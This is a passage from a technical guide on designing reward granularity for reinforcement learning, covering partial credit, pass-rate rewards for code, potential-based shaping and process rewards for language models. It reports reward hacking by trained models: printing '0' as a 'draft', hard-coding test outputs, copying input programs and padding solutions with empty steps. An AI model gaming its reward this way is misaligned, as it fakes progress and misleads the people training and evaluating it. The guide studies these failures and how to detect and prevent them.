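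Overlap credit can reward hedging. Suppose an agent is choosing between two one-word answers, each with a 50 per cent chance of being right. Naming one earns an average F1 of 0.5, while naming both earns 0.67 every time, even though that response is never exactly right. The coarser exact-match reward would favour the single answer, which would earn 0.5 on average instead of zero.

Verma therefore rates the risk of a continuous reward by how closely the reward matches the goal. Overlap between boxes carries little risk because it is nearly the same as the goal. Word overlap and the share of tests that a program passes are riskier.

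### Share of tests passed against all tests passed

Code is the best place to test the advice, because unit tests already provide partial credit. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a binary reward, which was 1 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise, with a pass-rate reward, which was the share of tests passed.

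They trained three models on 3,521 Python problems from two programming benchmarks and tested them on 403 others. Each run made 768 updates, each using 64 problems with 16 programs per problem. They trained all three models with GRPO and one of them also with RLOO, the leave-one-out method. In the table, pass@1 is the chance that a single program passes all its tests, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 does.

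| Model and algorithm | pass@1, binary | pass@1, pass rate | pass@16, binary | pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

In the first row's runs, the pass-rate reward led clearly early in training, but the lead had almost disappeared by the end. Under RLOO, even the early lead was much weaker. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO had amplified the differences between partly correct programs by dividing by the standard deviation.

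The two rewards also taught the model to solve nearly the same problems. In the first row's runs, both models solved 2,650 of the training problems and neither solved 774, which together make up 97 per cent. Each model alone solved about half of the remaining 97 problems. If partial credit made it possible to learn problems that the binary reward couldn't teach, the pass-rate model should have solved many more of those 97 than the binary-reward model did.

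This is good evidence against a large benefit on problems like these. The evidence that partial credit does harm is weaker. Pass@16 fell by about two points in all four comparisons, but all four used the same test problems, and Li and colleagues give no error bars. In the first row's runs, the binary model solved 15 test problems that the pass-rate model missed, and missed 8 that the pass-rate model solved. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Li and colleagues also used the same training settings for both rewards, so either reward might do better with settings tuned for it.

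### Why the extra signal didn't help

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that the pass rate was nearly binary in practice because a program tends to pass all its tests or none. Excluding groups in which every reward was equal, 78 per cent of groups had at least three different rewards, and 47 per cent of programs earned a reward between 0 and 1.

They then measured where the updates were pushing the model. They took an early checkpoint and 392 problems on which none of the 16 sampled programs passed every test. The binary reward gives no update on these problems, so this is where partial credit should help most. For each problem, they obtained a correct solution $y^*$ from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They applied one small update based on the 16 failed programs, which changed the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and calculated

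$$\Delta = \log \pi_{\theta'}(y^* \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$$

If $\Delta$ is positive, the update made the correct solution more likely. With pass-rate rewards, $\Delta$ clustered tightly around zero. When the researchers added a reworded copy of the correct solution to each group, $\Delta$ became clearly positive under both rewards.

The comparison with the reworded copy mainly confirms that the method can detect progress, since the added program was a version of the one being measured. The method tracks only one correct solution per problem, so it would miss an update that made a different correct solution more likely.

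To see why the updates had so little effect, Li and colleagues repeated the measurement on 20 problems with one failed program at a time. In many groups, some programs made the correct solution more likely and others made it less likely, so their effects largely cancelled out.

The cancelling makes sense given how the programs failed. One problem was to compute, for each number in a grid, the product of all the others, modulo 12345. One program multiplied everything into one enormous integer and then divided. It passed 84 per cent of the tests before it ran out of time. Another used a sound method but had a bug, and passed fewer. The pass-rate reward pushed the model towards the first program, although the second was much closer to a correct solution.

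DeepSeek-R1 then compared every failed program with the correct solution and labelled it either a fixable near miss or a dead end, such as a wrong algorithm or one that was too slow. On 318 of the 392 problems, the failed programs included both kinds. On 116 of those 318 problems (36.5 per cent), the best-scoring dead end passed more tests than the best-scoring near miss. This figure stayed between 29 and 37 per cent with different instructions or a different judge.

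On 57 per cent of the 392 problems, the update rewarded at least one dead end while penalising at least one near miss. With other judges and instructions, the figure fell to between 22 and 42 per cent, so this conflict is common, but its measured frequency depends on the judge and instructions used for labelling.

The best near miss still scored at least as well as the best dead end on almost two thirds of the mixed problems. The pass rate is a weak guide for telling the two apart, which is consistent with an early lead that later disappears.

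### Squared, weighted and delayed credit

Partial credit can be a nonlinear function of the pass rate, such as its square. Squaring cuts the credit for passing 84 per cent of tests from 0.84 to 0.71 and leaves a full pass at 1. This can change which behaviour earns the most reward on average. Suppose a brute-force method always passes 84 per cent of the tests, while a better method passes all of them three quarters of the time and none otherwise. With linear credit, brute force earns more on average, 0.84 against 0.75. The better method earns more with squared credit, 0.75 against 0.71, and with a binary reward, 0.75 against 0.

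Squaring has less effect on the update. Take a group of 16 programs in which one passes every test, eleven pass 80 per cent and four pass none. GRPO gives these advantages:

| Credit | Full pass | 80 per cent pass | No tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.09 | 0.53 | −1.72 |
| Squared | 1.64 | 0.45 | −1.66 |
| Binary | 3.87 | −0.26 | −0.26 |

Under linear credit, each of the eleven 80 per cent programs gets about half the advantage of the full pass, so most of the upward push goes to programs that fail. Squaring the credit helps little, because the eleven failures together still get three times the full pass's advantage. Their advantage turns negative only if the credit for an 80 per cent pass drops below 0.2, which would require raising the linear credit to roughly the eighth power.

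Squaring also keeps partly correct programs in the same order, so a program with a dead-end approach still earns more than a nearly correct one if it passes more tests. Only changing how the tests count can reverse that.

Li and colleagues gave more weight to harder tests, estimating each test's difficulty from how often three models, including the one they would train, passed it. They also tried the plain pass rate as the reward for the first 256 updates and the binary reward for the remaining 512. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with GRPO.

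| Reward | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 40.6 | 57.6 |
| Linear pass rate | 40.9 | 55.6 |
| Difficulty-weighted pass rate | 40.4 | 55.3 |
| Linear pass rate, then binary | 40.6 | 57.8 |

Weighting tests by difficulty didn't help. The idea came from Xiaomi's MiMo model, whose developers haven't published all the details, so a different weighting might work better. But no weighting can give credit to a nearly correct program that fails every test because of one bug. Starting with partial credit and then switching to the binary reward worked as well as using the binary reward throughout, so an early phase of partial credit seems harmless here but unnecessary.

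### When partial credit pays for giving up

The dead ends in the pass-rate experiment were at least attempts at the problem, but a badly chosen level of partial credit can reward a model for not trying. In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to write code in less common programming languages, with a reward of 1 for passing every test. In a side experiment with Lua, they added a reward of 0.2 for programs that ran without an error but gave the wrong output. The models learned to offer a "draft" answer that ignored the problem, such as a program that just printed "0".

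This was often the best choice available. Suppose a real attempt passes with probability $p$, crashes with probability $c$, and otherwise runs but gives the wrong output. Printing "0" earns 0.2 for certain, so a real attempt earns more only if

$$p + 0.2\,(1 - p - c) > 0.2, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{c}{4}$$

Before training, the model solved only about 11 per cent of problems on a Lua benchmark. On the hardest problems, where $p$ is close to zero, even a small risk of crashing makes printing "0" the better option. Keeping the partial credit small also gave little protection, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which makes a gap of 0.2 in a group with no correct program as large as a gap of 1.

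On 105 held-out problems from the same source as the training data, the success rate was 24.8 per cent with the plain reward and 13.3 and 15.6 per cent in two runs with partial credit. The drop on a second benchmark, from 23.0 per cent to 18.6 and 20.2, is less convincing because two other plain-reward runs with the same group size and temperature scored 19.9 and 21.6.

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried giving partial credit to programs that passed only the public tests, but models learned to hard-code the expected outputs. They went back to the binary reward and, for OCaml and Fortran, where the model almost never succeeded at first, added advice about common mistakes to the prompt. Learning began from a starting accuracy of 0.09 per cent, at which a batch of 128 programs contains a success only about one time in nine. A binary reward can therefore work from a much lower starting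 accuracy than the cliff picture suggests.

The shortcut can also be a valid answer. In *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model to make C++ programs run faster. An incorrect program earned 0 and a correct one earned its speed-up factor, so returning the original program unchanged earned 1. Before training, 74.4 per cent of the model's programs were incorrect, 23.5 per cent were correct but no faster, and 2.1 per cent were correct and faster. The model learned to copy its input under both GRPO and RLOO. More than 98 per cent of its programs were then correct, and its average reward settled just below 1.

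The model could do better than copying, whereas it had no better option than printing "0" on an impossible problem. With the researchers' own method, TailRL, the same model reached an average reward of 2.92. The reward already favoured faster programs, but training with GRPO and RLOO converged on copying before the model had produced enough of them.

TailRL extends MaxRL, which the previous section described, from binary to continuous rewards. It treats every reward threshold as a separate pass mark and divides the credit for each one among the answers that clear it. If the rewards in a group of $N$ are sorted from lowest to highest, the weights are

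$$\omega_{(i)} = \omega_{(i-1)} + \frac{r_{(i)} - r_{(i-1)}}{N - i + 1}$$

starting from $r_{(0)} = \omega_{(0)} = 0$. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average weight. Suppose 12 of 16 programs fail, three are copies worth 1, and one is three times as fast and worth 3. The four correct programs share the credit up to 1, so each gets a quarter, and the fast one gets the remaining 2 to itself. After subtracting the average, its advantage is 33 times that of a copy. With ordinary mean subtraction, it would be only 4.2 times as large.

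A designer could also remove the shortcut by rewarding only speed gained, so that a copy earns 0, but this would make the signal sparser. If the 2.1 per cent of programs that were faster were spread evenly across problems, about 29 per cent of groups of 16 would contain one at the start of training.

### When more levels help

The strongest evidence for a continuous reward comes from a task where an answer can be partly right. Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained a network to draw a box around an object in a photo. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover, which is 1 for a perfect match. They used either the IoU itself as the reward or a binary reward for exceeding an IoU threshold. The table gives the approximate share of test images on which the trained network exceeded each IoU value.

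| Training reward | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if IoU is above 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |
| 1 if IoU is above 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |
| IoU itself | 78% | 63% | 39% |

Each binary reward worked well up to its threshold but much less well beyond it, because a box that barely passed earned as much as a perfect one. The comparison is fair even though the binary runs used MaxRL and the continuous run used TailRL, because the two methods are identical when the reward is binary.

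The stricter threshold did better at 0.75 and 0.9 and no worse at 0.5. If a designer has to use a single threshold, it makes sense to choose the strictest one that the agent already meets often enough to learn from. This network started from a pretrained image model and drew at least 16 boxes per image, which made a strict threshold easier to meet.

A continuous reward doesn't guarantee good results under every algorithm. GRPO and RLOO also trained on the raw IoU, but did worse with 1,024 boxes per image than TailRL did with 16. Ramasubramanian and colleagues also trained a small model to find the shortest path through a maze, giving it partial credit for ending closer to the exit. When the starting model found a shortest path only about once in 10,000 attempts, GRPO and RLOO failed to learn reliably even with partial credit, while TailRL succeeded.

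Clicking on a button is pass/fail, since any point inside the button will do. That may be why the averages for 2, 4, 6 and 8 reward levels were so close in *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations*. The six-level version wasn't consistently better on individual benchmarks either, with the highest score on one (63.1) and the lowest on another (51.6). The whole reinforcement learning stage added only about two points to the score of the final model of this size, so the number of levels had little room to make a difference.

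The same researchers first tried a continuous reward but dropped it because its gradient was weak. They divided the distance from the click to the button by the largest possible distance on the screen, then subtracted the result from 1. On a 1920-by-1080 screen, missing by 20 pixels lowers the reward by at most about 0.02, while a click on the far side of the screen can lower it by close to 1. The reward therefore barely distinguished a near miss from a hit, which was the difference that mattered. A binary reward was more stable.

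The six-level version has two boundaries based on where the model was missing. About half of its misses were within a tenth of the largest possible distance, so one boundary is at that distance and the other is at the button's edge. These boundaries separate near misses from hits and from more distant misses.

### Choose levels that lead to full success

These results suggest judging any level of partial credit by whether an agent that moves up to it becomes more likely to succeed fully. Raising a box's IoU makes full success more likely, because a box with an IoU of 0.7 needs only a small adjustment to reach 0.8. Passing a larger share of tests only sometimes does so, and writing a program that prints "0" does not.

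The test takes little compute if the designer collects failed answers at each level and gives the model one chance to repair each. If 12 per cent of the programs that pass a fifth of their tests become fully correct, but only 10 per cent of those that pass four fifths, the higher level doesn't deserve more credit. The designer should include fresh attempts as a baseline, because a model may discard a bad program and start again. A successful repair doesn't prove that training would make the same improvement, so a short training run is still worthwhile.

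A designer can then choose the levels as follows:

1. Decide what the final result is worth to its user. If better results are worth more, start with a reward that reflects this. If only full success counts, start with a binary reward.
2. Measure how often the current model succeeds. If many groups contain both successes and failures, a pass/fail task probably needs no partial credit. If few do, try easier problems, larger groups or a more helpful prompt first.
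3. For each proposed level, write down the easiest way to reach it. Constant outputs, copied inputs, hard-coded tests and lists of several answers are good candidates. Drop any level that the model can reach without working on the problem.
4. Run the repair test on the levels that remain, and merge any that don't bring the model closer to full success.
5. Put the boundaries where the model's answers actually fall. A boundary that separates no answers has no effect.
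6. Set the credit for each level by comparing a safe partial result with a risky attempt. A certain credit of $k$ beats an attempt that earns 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise whenever $k > p$. With GRPO, also work out the advantages for a few typical groups, because the division can undo a careful choice of $k$.
7. If the goal is pass/fail, plan to switch to the binary reward once successes are common enough, and choose between versions by their rate of full success.

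Credit for something other than the main goal, such as good formatting or low cost, needs one more safeguard. When Verma simply added such bonuses to a search agent's reward, the agent collected them while its exact-match accuracy fell. Verma then made them depend on the answer:

$$R = F_1 + F_1 \cdot \operatorname{sigmoid}(F_1) \cdot B$$

Here $B$ is the sum of the bonuses and penalties. A completely wrong answer has an $F_1$ of 0 and earns no bonus. This is almost entirely due to the factor $F_1$, because the sigmoid only varies between 0.5 and 0.73 here. A partly overlapping answer still earns some of the bonus, so requiring an exact match would be safer where the model succeeds often enough.

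Exploitation is easiest to spot if the training log records full success separately from partial credit. Several patterns should prompt a closer look:

- Partial credit rises much faster than full success, as it did in the runs that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues describe.
- The average reward holds steady or rises while a stricter score falls, as with Verma's search agent.
- The average reward settles near the value of one level while the outputs lose variety. In the C++ runs, the randomness of the model's outputs, measured by entropy, fell at least tenfold as the reward settled near 1.
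- Answers to unrelated problems start to look alike, or the model starts to call its answers drafts.

None of these patterns proves exploitation, since a model that is learning the task can also improve on easy levels first. Reading a few dozen outputs from the level where answers are accumulating usually shows whether the model is exploiting the reward, because a reader can easily spot a program that prints "0" even when its reward looks like progress.

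## Add rewards along the way without changing the goal

Partial credit rewards a better final result. A designer can also reward progress towards that result, which gives the agent feedback before it has ever succeeded. But the agent may then get more reward from making progress than from finishing.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting reward whenever it rode towards the goal.

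Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a short chain of states. Each move gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and moving towards the goal gives an extra 3. A move forward therefore gives 2 in total and a move back gives -1, so each round trip gives 1. Without discounting, an agent can collect unlimited reward by moving back and forth forever and never reaching the goal. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem for a soccer robot that gets a bonus for reaching the ball, because touching it repeatedly can earn more reward than scoring goals.

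### The potential-based shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards without this risk. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is usually a guess at how promising the state is. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gets extra reward for moving to a more promising state and loses that reward if it goes back. Adding this reward doesn't change which policies are optimal.

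Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proves this for episodes by adding up the extra rewards. In an episode that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T$, they come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If $G$ is the original return, the shaped return is therefore

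$$G' = G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent's actions can't affect $\Phi(s_0)$. If the final state's potential is zero, shaping lowers the expected return of every policy by the same amount, so the entire ranking of policies stays the same.

The requirement that final states have zero potential is easy to overlook, but breaking it can change which action is best. In Grześ's example, the agent chooses between two exits. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the shaped rewards are $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the agent prefers the first exit whenever $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.1. If both exit potentials are set to zero, the agent prefers the second exit, as it should.

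The same applies to any state where a time limit ends the episode, even if that state keeps its usual potential when the agent passes through it. In a task that never ends, a discount factor below 1 and a bounded potential are enough, because $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ approaches zero as $T$ grows. With $\gamma = 1$, every policy must eventually reach a terminal state.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the reward other than a potential-based one or a positive linear rescaling can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Such a change may still be harmless in a particular task. When there is no discounting, you can check the extra rewards by adding them up around a loop that the agent could repeat. If they come from a potential, the total is always zero.

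### A smooth potential and a coarse one

A corridor with five positions shows how granularity affects a potential. The agent starts at position 1, the exit is at position 5, and every move gives a reward of −1, with no discounting. The smooth potential is minus the number of moves left, so it rises from −4 to 0. The two-level potential is −2 at positions 1 and 2 and 0 from position 3 onwards.

| Move or route | No shaping | Smooth potential | Two-level potential |
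|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 to 3 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 to 4 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 to 5 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 back to 2 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 4 back to 3 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Straight to the exit | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| Same, but turning back once at 3 | −6 | −2 | −4 |

Turning back lowers the total reward by 2 under all three rewards, so walking straight out remains the best policy. The rewards differ in what the agent can learn from a single move. With the smooth potential, a forward move always earns more than a backward one. With the two-level potential, only moves between positions 2 and 3 earn something other than −1, so an agent at position 4 earns −1 whichever way it goes.

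Coarsening a reward can change which behaviour is best, as clipping did in Atari games, but coarsening a potential only gives the agent less guidance, however few levels the potential has.

If the two-level potential is replaced with a milestone bonus of 3 for each crossing from position 2 to position 3, with no extra penalty for crossing back, each round trip loses 2 and gains 3, so the agent should never leave the loop. Giving the bonus only once per episode removes the loop. But if the milestone is off the direct route, a bonus of 3 still justifies a detour of two moves. To keep the guarantee, the designer would have to subtract the bonus at the end of the episode.

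Coarse potentials are often easier to write than smooth ones. Klassen describes an experiment by Ng and colleagues in which an agent has to collect four flags in order and then reach a goal. One of their potentials was

$$\Phi(s) = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

where $n$ is the number of subgoals completed and $t$ is a rough estimate of the moves needed to reach the goal. It rises by a fifth of $t$ at each flag and is flat in between.

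In *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) build the levels automatically. In a maze of eight rooms, they treat each room as a single state, solve the resulting, much smaller problem, and use each room's value as the potential of every position inside it. Q-learning with this potential did better than an earlier method that used the same rooms but had to train two agents.

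### Which learners a potential can help

The theorem promises the right goal, not faster learning. Whether a potential speeds up learning depends on how the agent uses its rewards.

Methods such as Q-learning update their estimates after each move, so a shaped reward can guide the agent before it first reaches the exit. Wiewiora (2011) proves that a potential has the same effect on these updates as starting every $Q$ estimate at the potential of its state. The agent therefore gets a head start if the potential is good, but has to unlearn wrong estimates if it is bad.

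REINFORCE uses the whole return instead. By the same cancellation as before, the shaped return from time $t$ onwards is

$$G'_t = G_t - \Phi(s_t)$$

The potential has become a baseline, as Canonaco and colleagues point out, so it doesn't change the expected gradient. If every episode times out with the same return, REINFORCE's expected gradient is still zero, however smooth the potential is. In standard GRPO, which gives all the tokens of an answer the same advantage, undiscounted potential-based shaping has no effect. The answers in a group start from the same prompt, so shaping changes all their totals by the same amount, and subtracting the group mean removes the change.

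A designer could give REINFORCE a signal by leaving the potential in place when time runs out, so that episodes ending closer to the exit score higher. But the theorem requires this final potential to be zero, so keeping it risks changing which policy is best. The risk is smaller when the task has a single goal. Canonaco and colleagues prove that shaping then preserves the order of all policies that reach the goal within the time limit, even when the final potential isn't zero.

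### Sparse rewards in robot goal-reaching

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful robot learning has used direct shaping rewards that lack the theorem's guarantee. A common one penalises distance from the target at every time step. This speeds up learning but may produce worse behaviour.

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, compared three rewards on a simulated two-joint arm that has to move its fingertip to a target:

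- The guiding reward was minus the distance to the target at each step, or 1 inside the target.
- The contact reward was 1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere.
- The minimum-time reward was −1 at every step until the fingertip reached the target and almost stopped, which ended the episode.

The minimum-time reward never changes, so the agent can learn only from how long the episode lasts. (By the definition that counts non-zero rewards, it would be perfectly dense.)

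Over 30 training runs with each reward, the arm learned fastest with the guiding reward, while learning with the minimum-time reward was slower and more variable. But once trained, the minimum-time agents reached a large target about three times as fast as the agents trained on the guiding reward, and a small one about twice as fast. They also stayed inside the target longer. On the small target, they even earned more of the guiding reward than the agents trained on it. Training on the guiding reward therefore failed to find the behaviour that scored highest on it, rather than simply finding a different behaviour that the reward favoured.

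Sparsity alone doesn't explain the result. The contact reward is also sparse, yet agents trained on it did only as well as the guiding-reward agents or slightly better. Unlike both of these, the minimum-time version ended the episode at the target and required the arm to stop there. Agents trained on the other two rewards struggled to stop.

On two real robot arms, the minimum-time policies were only slightly faster than the guided ones, but they again stayed on the target longer. Four kinds of robot learned from camera images with the minimum-time reward, using between 1.1 and 4.4 hours of movement.

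This works only if the untrained agent sometimes reaches the goal by luck. Vasan and colleagues adjusted the time limit, aiming for at least 10 hits in the first 20,000 steps. On one arm, limits of 3 and 6 seconds gave about 13 hits, while 30 seconds gave about 8, probably because the arm spent longer stuck in unhelpful positions. Changing the limit didn't change the task, because when time ran out, the arm moved to a new starting position but the target and the running total of lost time stayed the same.

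### Process rewards for language models

Developers face the same choice when they train a language model to solve problems in steps. An outcome reward is based on the final answer, while a process reward is based on the steps that lead to it. The step scores often come from a process reward model, a network trained to predict whether each step is correct.

Most process rewards lack the theorem's guarantee because they reward the model with each step's score instead of the change in score between steps. A model can then earn more by writing more steps. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) saw this in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* when they trained Qwen2-1.5B on maths problems. Its solutions filled up with short, empty steps, some just a single word or an emoji. The reward model gave these steps low but positive scores, such as 0.12 or 0.20. In the main training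 set-up, a correct answer earned 5 and a step could earn almost 1, so six highly rated steps could earn more than a correct answer.

Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with 0, so ordinary steps get no reward and poor ones get a negative reward. Delta gives each step its score minus the next step's score. The later scores then cancel, as potentials do, and the total is the first step's score plus the reward for a correct answer. This doesn't quite match the theorem's form, because the model can still gain from a first step that the network scores highly, but it can no longer gain by adding steps.

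| Reward | Accuracy on the MATH benchmark |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 24.9% |
| Correct answer only | 30.6% |
| Correct answer plus step scores | 11.2% |
| Same, with Clip | 30.3% |
| Same, with Delta | 30.7% |
| Same, with both | 31.4% |

The 11.2 per cent comes from the first of five passes through the data, and performance got worse after that. The remedies clearly prevent the damage. There is weaker evidence that the step scores then improve results, because the best version gained less than a point over rewarding correct answers alone. Gains on the larger and more specialised models were also mostly small when each model gave its most likely answer.

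Summing the scores can make solutions too short as well as too long. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that learned to write long passages of thinking without solving the problem. In another case, the model learned to favour answers with fewer steps, because the baseline penalised longer answers more heavily even when their total scores were equal. In a third, it stopped writing steps altogether. The paper proposes judging a solution by its worst step instead, so that extra steps can't raise the score. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) finds reports of both failures in several other studies.

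### What step-by-step credit costs

A process reward that resists padding can still be a poor use of compute. Singh and colleagues credit each segment of a solution with the change in its estimated chance of success, so the credits largely cancel, as they do with potential-based rewards. Every solution has six segments, so the model can't earn extra reward by adding more. As described earlier, this method led outcome-only GRPO by 1.5 points at equal updates on Qwen2.5-1.5B but trailed it by 14.3 at equal tokens. That comparison comes from a set of 1,668 runs on six models.

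Token counts somewhat overstate the compute needed for the sampled continuations, because the system generates them in large batches, scores them and discards them without training on them. For the same number of tokens, a run with the process reward took 0.14 GPU-hours and a run without it took 0.43. At equal training time, the deficit falls to 7.8 points.

Singh and colleagues also tried ways to estimate the chance of success with less compute, including a learned critic that predicts it from the model's internal state. The change in the critic's prediction over each segment can serve as that segment's credit, or the critic can serve only as a baseline for the final reward.

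| Source of step credit | Difference at equal tokens | Difference at equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 continuations per cut | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| 2 continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, change in prediction | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, as a baseline | +0.7 | −0.7 |

With equal tokens, four continuations also fell short by 8 to 10 points on three Qwen3 models. The two Llama models were used only in the prompt-selection tests described below, so the equal-token evidence comes from one family of small models.

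A separate experiment added the process reward at different weights and compared runs after the same number of updates. At low weights, the model finished within 3 points of plain GRPO. At a high weight, it lost 12.4 points and its outputs became much more random, even though its updates still pointed almost exactly along an independent estimate of the right direction. A good gradient on one batch therefore doesn't show that a long training run will succeed. Similar tests on SmolLM3-3B, which is outside the Qwen family, also found no gain. The only positive results came from single-run pilots on Phi-4.

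Other designs could do better. VinePPO, which samples nine continuations at every reasoning step, reportedly reached the peak accuracy of the standard algorithm PPO in as little as a third of the time. Singh and colleagues tested a variant that used VinePPO's credit assignment but not the rest of its method, and it finished 1.1 points behind outcome-only GRPO at equal training time.

### Why a study of a smaller model found a large gain

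In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) report a very different result. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, and varied the weight on a process reward.

| Weight on process reward | Weight on outcome reward | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% |

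Their process reward was the share of a solution's steps that matched the calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. GRPO applied this single number to the whole answer. The reward was therefore finer but no denser, closer to partial credit than to the segment credits of Singh and colleagues.

| | Singh and colleagues | Palandye and colleagues |
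|---|---|---|
| Source of the extra information | More attempts by the same model | Reference solutions |
| Where the credit goes | Each segment | The whole answer |
| Share of tokens spent on it | 91%, with 4 continuations | None |
| Basis of comparison | Updates, tokens and training time | Updates |
| Runs per condition | 5 or more in the main comparisons | 1 |

In both studies, the process reward does better at equal updates. Their conclusions about whether it helps appear to differ because Singh and colleagues count the compute used to generate the continuations, whereas matching steps against an existing solution takes almost no compute. A comparison at equal tokens would probably not reverse the GSM8K result.

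Cost can't explain why one lead is 1.5 points and the other is 10. A more likely reason is that the reference solutions contain information the final answer doesn't. They specify which intermediate numbers to compute, whereas a continuation shows only whether the model can already finish from a given point. Palandye and colleagues also sampled only five answers per prompt, so on hard prompts a binary reward would often mark all five wrong and provide no training signal, while the fractional reward could still distinguish between the failures.

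Chance may also explain part of the gap. With 1,319 test questions, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so the choice of questions can't explain a 10-point lead. But each condition was run only once, so the results don't show how much scores vary between runs. The mixture with a process weight of 0.1 scored 4.5 points lower than the outcome reward alone. The two rewards may conflict, as Palandye and colleagues suggest, or the drop may be ordinary variation in training.

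The process reward doesn't seem to have improved the steps. According to the abstract, it led to more valid reasoning and solutions closer to the reference length, but the results on a 45-question sample show the opposite. Only 22 per cent of the process-trained model's solutions had valid reasoning, against 40 per cent with the outcome reward. The share of steps that matched the reference, which the process reward directly rewarded, was also lower (64 against 77 per cent). The sample is small, but it doesn't support the idea that accuracy rose because the reasoning improved. It would also be useful to test training directly on the same reference solutions, since a designer who has them could do that instead.

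### Choosing prompts instead of scoring steps

Singh and colleagues found that extra compute was better used to choose which problems to train on. For each update, they drew 24 candidate prompts and had a simple critic predict the model's chance of solving each one. They trained on the six with predicted chances closest to 50 per cent, plus two chosen at random. The predictions take some time but don't require generating any tokens.

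Qwen3-0.6B gained 1.7 points at equal tokens and 1.0 at equal training time, while Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 0.8 and 0.5. Both models' gains held up with new random seeds and on new problems. Picking eight of the same 24 candidates at random gave no such gain, so the improvement came from which prompts were chosen. On the same pool of problems, the other four models showed no significant benefit.

Choosing prompts of middling difficulty produced fewer dead groups in every setting at the standard learning rate, but accuracy rose in only some of them. Whether the candidates were too hard on average was a better predictor of gains in accuracy. When the model was likely to fail more than half of them, choosing prompts with a success rate near 50 per cent made training easier, and this usually helped. When the candidates were already easy, the same rule made training harder and gave no gain. This account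 held in five of six further tests whose hypotheses Singh and colleagues had written down in advance. In two of those tests, they aimed for prompts with a 25 per cent chance of success, and the gain disappeared.

Discarding dead groups after generating them, as DAPO does, lost 1.8 points at equal tokens because the discarded answers counted towards the budget.

Even the successful version helped mainly early in training. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, its lead peaked at 2.6 points before training was a fifth complete, then shrank. On Qwen3-0.6B, most of the lead had disappeared by the time training reached twice the original budget, and plain GRPO with double the learning rate matched the method without choosing prompts.

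## Decide how finely to use a learned score

No program can check whether a letter is tactful or an explanation is clear, so developers train reward models to score such answers. The scores usually run to several decimal places. The designer has to decide whether the agent should learn from every difference in score or treat the smaller ones as ties.

### What the scores mean

Developers usually train a reward model on comparisons, in which an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, set out the standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model. The chance that an annotator picks answer $y$ over answer $y'$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

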